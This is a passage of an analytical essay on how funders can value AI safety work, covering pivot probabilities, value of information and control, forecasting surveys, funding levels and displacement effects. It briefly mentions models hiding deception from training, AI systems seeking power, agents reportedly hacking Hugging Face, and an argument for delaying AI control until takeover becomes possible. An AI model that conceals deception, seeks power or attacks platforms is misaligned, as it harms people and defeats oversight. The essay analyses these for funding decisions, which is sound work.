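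Half a percentage point makes such a difference because coin tosses average out. The leader's expected advantage is 1.2 million votes, and chance would typically move it by only about 11,000. The formula therefore implies that a candidate who is one point ahead is certain to win, which no forecaster believes.

The mistake is to treat p as known. Gelman and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that even in the state with the fewest voters, coin-toss variation is about 0.1 percentage points of the vote, while real forecasts of a state miss by about 3 percentage points. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of a tie among 120 million voters is 5 in 120 million, or 1 in 24 million.

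They also checked 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, of which 6 had a margin under 10 votes, 49 under 100 and 585 under 1,000. The number of close races grows roughly in proportion to the margin, so it is reasonable to estimate the frequency of ties from near-ties. The estimate is about one tie in 40,000 House elections.

Brennan's main complaint is that Gelman dismisses the binomial approach, which most of the literature uses, without showing where Brennan and Lomasky go wrong. The 1998 paper doesn't discuss them by name, but it explains convincingly what is wrong with binomial models in general.

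Brennan also finds it artificial to call a single vote decisive, because counting has errors and lawyers and judges may end up settling a very close election. This changes the expected effect of a vote less than it seems to. Suppose a candidate who is 1,000 votes behind is sure to lose the legal fight, one who is 1,000 ahead is sure to win it, and each vote in between raises the chance of winning by 1 in 2,000. A vote then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing the result at each of 2,000 margins, instead of being certain to change it at one. If those margins are about equally likely, the vote's overall chance of changing the result is the same.

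Whether voting is worthwhile also depends on what the voter cares about. Gelman and colleagues summarize an argument by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), who compare a vote to a lottery ticket whose prize goes to the whole country. Suppose a voter thinks the better candidate would be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The prize is $15 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of winning it is worth $1,500. For a voter who cares only about their own $50, the same chance is worth a tiny fraction of a cent. The argument is strongest in swing states. In a short essay, Gelman tells voters in Utah, Wyoming and Massachusetts that the presidential race may not be worth their time, though local races might be.

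### Ord's lower bound

The philosopher Toby Ord found a way to settle much of the dispute without a forecasting model. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, discusses the proof. It needs the number of voters, n, the underdog's chance of winning, u, and one assumption, that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. The conclusion is that

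chance of a decisive vote ≥ 2u ÷ n

If about 7 million people vote in Pennsylvania and the underdog has a 40% chance of winning the state, the probability of a tie is at least 1 in 8.75 million, assuming the probabilities of the possible vote counts have a single peak. A tie divides those counts into two halves of about 3.5 million each, and the peak can be in only one of them. In the other half, the probabilities rise or stay level as the count gets closer to a tie, so a tie is at least as likely as the average result there. That half has a total probability of at least 0.4, since one candidate has a 40% chance of winning and the other 60%. Its average result therefore has a probability of at least 0.4 ÷ 3.5 million, which is 1 in 8.75 million.

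This is only the chance of deciding Pennsylvania. To get the chance of deciding the presidency, we multiply it by the chance that a tied Pennsylvania would decide the election. The commenter on Neyman's post used 35% for this, which gives 1 in 25 million. That is a lower bound, and Neyman's original estimate of 1 in 3 million is about eight times as high.

Ord's bound is sometimes shortened to "about one in the number of voters", which is right only when both candidates have a real chance. In the comments on Gelman's post, one reader called a mathematical floor of 1/n ludicrous, and Gelman agreed that it fails for California, where a tie is far less likely than 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's proof, because the bound shrinks with the underdog's chances. If the underdog had a 0.1% chance in a state with 16 million voters, the floor would be 1 in 8 billion.

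The bound also implies that anyone who accepts the binomial figure of 1 in 10^2,610 for the chance of a tie must think the underdog has essentially no chance of winning, which is absurd for a race with a one-point lead in the polls.

### Decisions that are not votes

The most useful lesson from elections is to ask how close a contest would be if the overall outcome depended on it. Suppose a state legislature is evenly split on an AI safety bill, but only because the political climate is so favourable that Congress is about to pass a stronger law. The state vote is close but would probably change little, like the 1984 presidential vote in Massachusetts, which Reagan narrowly won during a national landslide.

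Gelman and colleagues note that people are bad at judging probabilities close to zero, so it is better to break such a probability into parts and estimate the parts from related events that happen more often. Their estimate of the probability of a tie drew on near-ties in House elections. Bills that failed by a few votes could serve the same purpose in AI policy, although there are far fewer of them than House elections.

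Election forecasting is more precise than any similar analysis of AI safety and governance can be. A presidential candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win, but nobody has a comparable rule for how laboratory safeguards, laws and technical results combine into a good outcome. Forecasters can use decades of results to estimate how strongly states move together. But a company decides only once whether to release a particular model, its executives aren't polled beforehand, and outsiders can only guess how its decision is related to what Congress does.

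The states also rank in roughly the same order by political leaning from one election to the next, so a single national swing explains much of the results. AI decisions may have no such order. A federal law could make a developer more careful, or it could persuade the developer that its own safeguards are no longer necessary. Ord's bound doesn't help with a yes-or-no decision by one company, because it relies on spreading probability over millions of possible vote counts, and such a decision has only two possible results.

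Even in elections, the smallest probabilities depend heavily on the model. When Gelman and colleagues replaced the normal curve with one that makes extreme results more likely, the chance that a vote in Washington, D.C. would decide the 2008 election rose from 5 in 10^85 to 2 in 10^12. Ohio's figure fell only from 3.4 to 3.1 in 100 million. An estimate for an AI decision is more trustworthy if it also changes little under different assumptions about extreme cases. Estimates for votes in legislatures are the most likely to pass this test because the rules are known and analysts can count the supporters.

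## What it is worth to learn a fact and what it is worth to change it

A funder who is unsure whether a bill matters can pay for research on it first or support it right away. Decision analysis, which applies probability to practical choices, offers a way to value both options. The value of information about a point is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the decision maker learns the result before choosing. The value of control is how much better things turn out, on average, if someone can set the result instead of leaving it to chance.

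Analysts describe the value of information as the most a decision maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal a fact before a decision, and the value of control as the most they should pay a wizard to change it. Shachter and Heckerman's *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* credits the value of information to Ronald Howard's 1967 work and the value of control to James Matheson's 1990 work.

### The H and K example

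Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes. Programme 1 promotes a new technique for monitoring AI systems. It yields 10 units of value if the technique works on the next generation of models (hypothesis H, which has a probability of 0.5) and −6 if it doesn't, because developers will have relied on it. Programme 2 improves security at the laboratories and yields 3 units either way. The numbers are invented.

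Programme 1 is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 on average, so the best choice now is programme 2, which is worth 3. A funder who could first learn whether H is true would choose programme 1 if it is and programme 2 if it isn't, and would get 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 on average, so learning whether H is true is worth 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. A funder who could make H true would choose programme 1 and get 10 for certain, so making H true is worth 10 − 3 = 7.

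A second uncertain point, K, might be whether the great powers stay at peace. K also has a 0.5 probability of going well, and it raises the value of both programmes by 20 if it does and lowers it by 20 if it doesn't. Programme 2 is still one unit better on average whatever happens with K. The funder would therefore choose Programme 2 even after learning K, so learning it is worth nothing, while securing the good result would be worth 20.

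| Point | Probability | Value of learning it | Value of securing the good result | Share of the outcome's variance under programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H: the technique works | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 0% |
| K: peace lasts | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

H and K are equally uncertain. Under the funder's current plan, all the uncertainty about the outcome comes from K, so ranking by variance would direct the research budget to K, where it is useless, and leave out H, which is worth both learning and changing. K does rank first for control, but only someone who can keep the peace can gain the 20 units, and variance doesn't measure whether anyone can.

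The general definitions are:

value of information = average value of the best action after each possible answer − value of the best action now

value of control = value of the best action once the point is set to its best result − value of the best action now

If the same action is best whatever the answer is, the two terms in the first definition are equal, so the value of information is zero. It can't be negative, because the decision maker can always ignore the answer (*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of a textbook on AI).

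The value of information depends on which actions are available. Suppose a third programme yields nothing by itself but halves the loss if K goes badly. It is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5 on average, so it becomes the best choice. Learning K is now worth 1.5, because a funder who knew peace would last would choose programme 2 instead.

A fact is most worth learning when its probability is at the point where the funder's best choice switches, which need not be 50%. In the example, programme 1 becomes the better choice once H's probability passes 0.5625, and learning whether H is true is worth most at that point, about 3.9. If programme 2 yielded 9 instead of 3, the switch would come at about 0.94. Learning whether H is true would then be worth most when H was already almost certain, because the two programmes would have equal expected yields there.

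### Imperfect studies and imperfect control

Real studies are sometimes wrong. If a study of H gives the right answer 80% of the time, a favourable result raises H's probability to 0.8 and makes programme 1 worth 6.8. After an unfavourable result, the funder chooses programme 2 and gets 3. The average of the two outcomes is 4.9, so the study is worth 1.9, a little over half as much as perfect information. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.3, and one that is right 56% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would leave programme 2 ahead.

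A study is therefore worth at most the value of perfect information. The textbook illustrates this with a fire alarm that somebody may have tampered with. Knowing whether somebody had tampered with it would improve the expected result by at most 1.7 units, so a tampering sensor is worth no more than that, however accurate it is.

Control is usually imperfect too. Matheson and Matheson (2005) combined the two calculations in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* by treating observation and control as interventions that modify the structure of a decision problem. They describe an intervention by its purity and its quality. A pure intervention affects the rest of the situation only through its target. Quality is a number between 0 and 1 that analysts can use to compare imperfect interventions and to avoid recommending one merely because a perfect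 version would be valuable.

Making H true is worth 7, but raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.55 is worth nothing by itself, because programme 1 would then yield 2.8 on average, still less than programme 2. If the funder will learn whether H is true before choosing, the same increase is worth 0.35. Each percentage point added to the probability of K is worth 0.4, starting with the first, whether or not the funder learns anything.

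Shachter and Heckerman give two examples of impure interventions. A software upgrade fixes some bugs and introduces others. In the horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. Campaigning for a federal AI law would be impure if it also provoked the law's opponents into attacking state laws.

Control can even be worth less than information. In the fire alarm example, smoke is a sign of fire, and the agent can check for it before deciding whether to call for help. If the agent instead made or prevented smoke without knowing whether there was a fire, the expected result would fall from −22.6 to −23.2, because smoke would no longer be a sign of fire. A laboratory that trains a model until it stops showing signs of deception may have the same problem if the training removes the signs but not the deception.

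Even a perfect study of H is worth nothing if the funder must choose a programme before the results are in. If the funder can wait, but both programmes may close in the meantime and leave nothing to fund, waiting for perfect information is worthwhile as long as the chance of closure is below 54%. For the study that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 39%. Both limits are lower if the study is expensive.

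### When the direction of the effect is in doubt

The funder knew which result was good for H and K, but people can be unsure whether a law would help or harm even when it is highly pivotal. In the three-point example, $1 million spent on a federal law gained 0.09 percentage points if the law was strong enough to be sufficient on its own, and lost 1.71 points if it was weak and removed the state law. A funder should therefore support the law only if it is more than 95% likely to be strong.

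The more pivotal a law is, the more good or harm a funder can do by supporting it. Suppose a law has a 30% chance of saving the overall outcome and a 30% chance of ruining it, and $1 million can raise or lower its chance of passing by 2 percentage points. Funding the law without knowing which effect it would have gains nothing on average. A funder who knew would support the law if it would save the outcome and oppose it if it would ruin the outcome, gaining 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points on average. If the chances of saving and ruining the outcome were each 3%, the same knowledge would be worth 0.12 points. The funder is equally unsure in both cases whether the law would help or harm, but resolving that doubt is worth ten times as much for the more pivotal law.

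Research should therefore usually come before action at such points, unless waiting would mean losing the chance to act. Suppose the funder already leans towards the law, believing it has a 40% chance of saving the outcome and a 20% chance of ruining it. Supporting it now gains 0.4 points on average. A study that identifies the direction correctly 80% of the time would raise this to 0.72 points, but only if it is finished before the vote. Leaving aside the study's cost, the funder should wait if the chance that the vote comes first is below 44%, and otherwise act now.

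### Bates's attempt to find the most informative steps

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates made an early attempt to work out which facts about AI risk are most worth learning. Bates used a model by Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six steps in a row. For example, it must be hard to build AI systems that share human goals, and people must then fail to contain one that doesn't. Bates asked people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. Of the 42 who replied, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists.

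Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each combining six answers drawn at random from different respondents. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. The results are lopsided because a single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% already give a product of about 1.3%.

Bates presented 1.6%, the geometric mean of the 5,000 forecasts (the 5,000th root of their product), as the best estimate of the risk. This is the wrong average for a decision that people must make without knowing which forecast is right. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the chance of a catastrophe is about 15%, but the geometric mean is 1.7%. One reader in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk* asked whether anything justifies forming odds from a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another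 replied that a geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, with exceptions. That may be so, but combining opinions about one world is a different task from averaging over several possible worlds.

Bates's advice to funders depends less on the 1.6%. Bates recommended preparing one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one, and spending much more on finding out which world we live in, since this could save trillions of dollars on unnecessary protection. This is a value-of-information argument, because the answer would change what people do. But the trillions are a guess, because Bates didn't estimate how well each strategy would work in each world.

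The essay is also inconsistent about what to study. Its detailed results favour studying whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power, but its summary names how easy it is to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (alignment).

Bates admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, because it draws each answer separately. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think containment is hard, and drawing the answers separately loses that correlation. The method also assumes that a catastrophe happens only if every step in a single chain occurs. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models of this general kind and argues that the relationships between layers of protection can make the risk higher than it first appears.

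Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave the essay one of its $25,000 third prizes (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has measured much more carefully which questions would change people's estimates of AI risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term forecasts. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would greatly change this estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with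 a new estimate of the risk at the end of each branch.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then put the best-scoring questions, and a few others for comparison, into a longer survey. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in that survey, while 11 experts each answered a random selection. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at about 17%.

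The score for a question is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. If an answer moves the forecast from u to v, the size of the move is

v × ln(v/u) + (1 − v) × ln((1 − v)/(1 − u))

and the score is the average size of the move divided by the initial uncertainty, −u × ln(u) − (1 − u) × ln(1 − u).

One superforecaster, for example, put the risk of extinction at 0.1% but would have raised it to 10% if AI systems were keeping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030. The forecaster gave that a 0.5% chance. A yes would count as a move of 0.367, while a no would lower the forecast to about 0.05%, a move of only 0.00015. Weighted by probability, the average move is about 0.002, which is 25% of the initial uncertainty of 0.0079, so the question scores 25%. A question can therefore score highly even when the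 forecaster is almost sure of its answer.

| Question | Superforecasters' probability of yes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6% | 6.34% |
| AI keeps many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | 16% | 3.55% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system by 2050 because it seeks power | 38% | 1.59% |
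| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 53% | 0.14% |

The question closest to 50% has the lowest score in the table. The ranking at the top depends heavily on individual forecasters. One superforecaster's score of 25% makes up almost nine-tenths of the average for the question about voting and travel, and a single strong opinion also raised the score of the question about a million deaths. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

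The evidence is stronger for the comparison with existing questions. McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

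How informative a question is depends on what a person already believes. The experts' top question was whether aligned AI with general abilities would still not exist by 2070, which scored almost 15% with them and 0.4% with the superforecasters. The institute's companion study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, found a similar split. People worried about AI wanted to know about alignment, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or demonstrations of harmful AI. In *Conditional Trees*, all the superforecasters were sceptical and almost all the experts were worried, so we can't tell whether the groups disagreed because of their forecasting skill or their views on the risk.

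It is also unknown whether people would change their minds as they predicted. Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk between July 2023 and early 2024, perhaps because of the news or because they had thought through the scenarios. The institute suggests surveying the participants again when the first questions resolve in 2030. It has also opened some of the most informative questions to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

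*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay that builds on the institute's measure, proposes using it to compare two experts' overall views of a problem and find where they disagree. It also describes a small contest in which people rated questions without knowing who had written them. On average, the raters found questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, now a very old model, more informative than those from the human participants. Writing good questions was much of the work in *Conditional Trees*, so AI could make the method far less laborious.

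### Does a different forecast mean a different decision?

McCaslin and colleagues call their score the "value of information", but it has no term for actions or their results. They argue that an event matters for policy in proportion to how strongly it is related to the final outcome and how likely people are to observe it. K is a counterexample because it is strongly related to the outcome and has an even chance of going well, yet knowing how it will turn out would not help the funder.

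The gap between the two measures can be very large. Suppose a government is choosing between two safety policies, and the estimated risk of catastrophe is 20% under either. Answering one question would change that estimate to 30% or 10%, with equal probability, whichever policy the government chooses. Answering another would show which policy has a risk of 19% and which has a risk of 21%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The first question scores about a hundred times as high as the second on the institute's measure. Yet answering it leaves the risk at 20% on average, while answering the second lets the government reduce it to 19%.

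A high score does not prove that changing the answer would help, either. The superforecasters thought extinction somewhat less likely if no aligned AI with general abilities existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took this as a sign that no AI with general abilities existed at all. Stopping people from aligning such systems would hardly make the world safer. Shachter and Heckerman use income tax to make the same distinction between learning a fact and changing it. Choosing to pay no tax would be pleasant, but learning that you will pay none may mean that you have lost your job.

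Some decisions do depend on the forecast itself, such as how to divide money between AI risk and other problems. Suppose a donor funds AI safety only if the risk of extinction is above 3%. One answer to the question about voting and travel would raise the experts' estimate from 17% to about 32%, and if no developer had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050, their estimate would fall to about 10%. Both results are above 3%, so neither would change the decision of a donor who shared the experts' views. In a later survey, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.94% on average, and at 6.2% if AI had killed over a million people and experts also judged extinction-level pathogens feasible. They thought that combination only 3% likely, but it would lead a donor who shared their views to start funding AI safety.

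The value of learning a fact also depends on who will use it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of speculative risk estimates, but allows that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. On that view, the answer to a question could be worth much more to a donor than to a legislature.

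To turn the institute's score into a value of information, forecasters would have to estimate the risk for each answer under each available policy. With two answers and two policies, they would make four conditional forecasts per question instead of two. The institute's plan for future projects includes a later stage in which experts and forecasters predict which policies would reduce risk most and what they would cost. Asking for those predictions separately for each answer would show which questions are worth studying before choosing a policy.

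## How far money and work move a point, and how others respond

The three-point example assumed how far $1 million would move each point, but a real funder has to estimate this. The estimate depends on how the point responds to the total effort behind it, and on how much a donation adds to that total after other donors, companies and opponents react.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

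Effective altruists often compare whole problems by multiplying three quantities:

importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

The share solved and the percentage increase cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. For a problem that people either solve or don't, the share solved is the probability of solving it.

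Suppose that solving a problem is worth $10 billion and that each 1% increase in resources solves another 0.1% of it. If the field has $10 million, an extra $1 million is a 10% increase. It solves about 1% of the problem, which does about $100 million of good. If the field already has $1 billion, the same $1 million is a 0.1% increase and does about $1 million of good.

Tractability times neglectedness equals responsiveness in the product rule. Importance covers both the value at stake and the pivot probability, and the second is easy to forget. A funder who rates the federal law's importance by the value at stake alone will overrate it about twentyfold, because its pivot probability is only 0.045.

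Dickens uses this kind of reasoning to argue for work on how advanced AI will treat animals. He supposes that an AI aligned with human values has an 80% chance of being good for animals. The remaining 20% risk is a smaller problem than misalignment, but work on it receives less than 5% of the resources that go to AI safety, so the next dollar may do more good on that work. The argument assumes that the two problems are about equally tractable.

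Tractability probably varies less than the other two factors. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable. A problem a tenth as tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, to be 10% solved. Most problems that people seriously consider working on fall between these extremes, unless nobody has a plan for solving them.

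### Problems of unknown difficulty

The framework treats a 10% increase in resources as equally useful in a small field and a large one. Cotton Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a reason to expect this when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Its examples of such problems include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

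The model assumes that people solve the problem once total spending reaches some threshold, and not at all before. Someone very unsure of the threshold should think it about as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. If the threshold could be anywhere from x to y, then:

chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve, the chance that the next dollar solves the problem, is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). It is inversely proportional to the total spent, so returns are logarithmic and each doubling of the total adds the same chance of success. Cotton Barratt's follow-up paper, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), uses the model to define tractability mathematically. In the formula, 1/z measures neglectedness and 1 ÷ ln(y/x) measures tractability.

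If the threshold lies between $1 million and $10 billion, each doubling of funding has a 7.5% chance of solving the problem. In a field that already has $10 million, an extra $1 million raises the chance of success by ln(11/10) ÷ ln(10,000), or about 1 percentage point. In a field with $1 billion, it raises the chance by about 0.01 points. The gain in the smaller field is 95 times as large, not quite 100, because the extra million itself makes that field noticeably less neglected.

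These chances apply before anyone has started work. If a field has spent $1 billion without success, the threshold in this example must lie between $1 billion and $10 billion, so the next million is more promising than it looked at the outset. But a long run of failure is also evidence that the problem may be impossible.

| What the funder assumes | Chance that the next $1 million succeeds, after $10 million | After $1 billion | Ratio |
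|---|---|---|---|
| Chances before any work | 1.03% | 0.011% | 95 |
| Spending so far has failed | 1.38% | 0.043% | 32 |
| Spending so far has failed, and the problem had a 50% chance of being impossible | 0.59% | 0.009% | 68 |

So the ratio of 95 is a fair guide for comparing two problems with the same room left below their upper limits. But it exaggerates how quickly returns fall within a single problem that people are sure they can solve for $10 billion.

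Returns can also be logarithmic across a field. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton Barratt assumes that the difficulties of a field's problems spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery outweighs the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each group of problems that is ten times harder takes ten times the resources and yields about the same benefit. If they work on everything in parallel, returns fall more slowly. In a model with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns imply. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. The paper also cites supporting data on drug approvals and other fields.

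### Thresholds, fixed costs and routine work

Logarithmic returns are an assumption for funders who know little about a problem, so a funder who knows more should use that knowledge. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but going from $1 million to $2 million obviously would not produce one and distribute it to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have made a difference. Cotton Barratt describes the general case, a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that requires 1,000 units of resources. The first 1,000 units can't complete the task, however neglected it is.

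A known but slow method has the opposite effect. If brute repetition is certain to solve a problem for 100,000 units, returns may be logarithmic most of the way and then jump near the end. Routine work has roughly constant returns. For example, briefing the last hundred legislators about AI costs about as much as briefing the first hundred. For elections and legislative votes, the usual assumption is a logistic response curve, on which money has the most effect when the contest is close.

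A small donation can help meet a fixed cost if other donors also contribute. Suppose a laboratory needs $10 million for computers before it can do anything, and other donors are equally likely to give any amount from nothing to $20 million. An extra $1 million then has a 1 in 20 chance of raising the total from below $10 million to at least that amount, just as one vote has a small chance of breaking a tie. If the others are sure to give less than $9 million, the chance is zero.

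### How much money there is, and where it goes

The 13 funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million in 2025, compared with the $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
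| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |

Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, although some of the new money is only planned. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the grants it described in June. The table also includes some money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

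Coefficient counts its giving differently in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

Funding has more than tripled in a year. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar would be worth less than a third of what it was a year ago if total spending to date had grown as fast. That total has grown more slowly, so the value of the next dollar has fallen less, unless the earlier work is now obsolete.

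Money is split less evenly between activities than between funders. According to Dickens, work to get safety policies adopted, such as drafting bills and briefing officials, receives less than 10% as much money as research. He also cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Both are quick estimates that predate most of the 2026 money. If returns are logarithmic and the two kinds of work are equally tractable and important, the funding gap Dickens describes would mean that an extra dollar for adoption does about ten times as much good as an extra dollar for research.

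### When someone else would have paid

A donation can have much less effect than the work it pays for. Suppose a funder gives $1 million to defend the state law in the three-point example, and the defence raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.225 percentage points. If there is an 80% chance that another funder would have paid for the same work, the donation's expected effect is only 20% of that gain, or 0.045 points.

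The other funder still has its million, though. If it would spend the money on the federal law, which gains 0.09 points per million, the donor's total counterfactual effect is 0.2 × 0.225 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.117 points, about half the original figure rather than a fifth. A donation that replaces another funder's is wasted only if that funder has no useful way to spend the money it saves.

This is a real possibility in AI safety, because Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker will direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The post argues that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually stays unspent for another year.

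Even on that account, the new grantmaker's contribution is to get the money spent a year earlier. If a year's delay makes grants 10% less valuable, directing $30 million is worth about $3 million in grants, minus whatever the grantmaker would have achieved in another job. The benefit is much larger if advanced AI arrives so soon that late grants are useless, which Coefficient considers possible.

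A commenter on the post found the shortage of grantmakers puzzling, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators for a month or two and the commenter could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million. Coefficient's side replied that a good organisation can still have a funding gap. It may want money from other sources, its extra projects may fall below Coefficient's bar, or it may be waiting in a queue that staff have no time to get through.

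What an outside donor's money achieves depends on which of these reasons applies. If an organisation is in the queue, the donation funds it until Coefficient gets to it. If a project is below the bar, Coefficient wouldn't otherwise provide the money, but its judgment is some evidence that the project does less good. If an organisation needs independent funders, the donor provides something that Coefficient can't, however much it gives. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that more funders would make the coalition more effective.

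Some work has no project to fund because nobody is doing it, so a capable founder is harder to replace there than a donor. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that most useful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. One example it gives is policy advocacy in neglected countries.

### Would AI companies do the work anyway?

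In September 2026 the essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* extended the replacement argument to AI companies. A company has commercial reasons to make its systems safe, since accidents damage its brand and can lead to lawsuits and regulation. In the essay's model, a company spends on safety until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to it than another dollar spent on making its systems more capable.

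Suppose a company reaches that level by spending $100 million on a certain kind of safety work. If donors pay for $10 million of the same work, the company needs to spend only $90 million, and the total is unchanged. The company may even put the savings into capabilities, although according to the essay, this effect is minor.

This happens only if the outside work is a close substitute for the company's own and the company notices it and cuts back. The company must also have been willing to do at least as much as the donors pay for. If it would have spent only $4 million, donors who supply $10 million displace that $4 million and add $6 million to the total.

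So a lot depends on how much companies would do on their own. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared the investment in safety to a rounding error. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave its highest grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers add their own safety controls to open models (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

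If the grades are roughly right, displacement is a bigger concern for work Anthropic would use than for work the failing companies would use. A public technique can help a company that would never have paid for it. But the grades measure practices rather than budgets, and they date from July 2026. That month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the essay, the attack gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety.

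Outside research can also change how much safety a company wants. If safeguards become cheaper, the company might use more of them, or it might accept the same risk as before and release a more capable system. The model leaves out both effects because it holds the company's safety target fixed. The essay acknowledges that some companies may care about more than profit. It also argues that people who care about catastrophic risks should do safety work inside companies, because others might satisfy the metrics while hiding the problems.

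According to the essay, visible failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. As the failures become rarer, the alarm fades and the effort falls again. Donors who prevent visible failures may therefore cause everyone else to do less.

The more strongly other people react to the donors' work, the less of its effect remains. Suppose that each extra unit of total effort leads others to cut their own by k units. If donors add one unit, total effort rises by 1 ÷ (1 + k). With k = 1, half of the donation's effect remains, and with k = 4, a fifth does. Other people's reactions can't cancel the effect completely unless k is infinite. According to the essay, real reactions are delayed and jerky, which makes k hard to estimate.

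The essay even suggests that reducing warning signs could be slightly harmful, because a severe but contained incident might lead to a treaty that prevents a later catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose a project directly lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but also lowers the chance of a useful warning by 1 point, and a treaty would lower the risk by 20 points. The project does net harm only if a warning would raise the chance of a treaty by more than 50 points. The threshold is higher if the incident itself hurts people.

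By the same reasoning, the essay questions whether companies should already use AI control, meaning measures that limit the damage a misaligned system can do. It suggests waiting until AI systems could take over the world without these measures. Nobody knows when that will be, and the essay acknowledges that it could be soon. This advice seems much weaker than the case against paying for work that a company is about to do, because starting too late could lead to an AI takeover, which is far worse than missing some warnings by starting too early.

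Displacement matters least for work that companies have little reason to do. The essay recommends policy advocacy and research on how to verify a treaty, and says displacement is less of a risk for ambitious alignment research that may only become useful later.

### Opponents who answer

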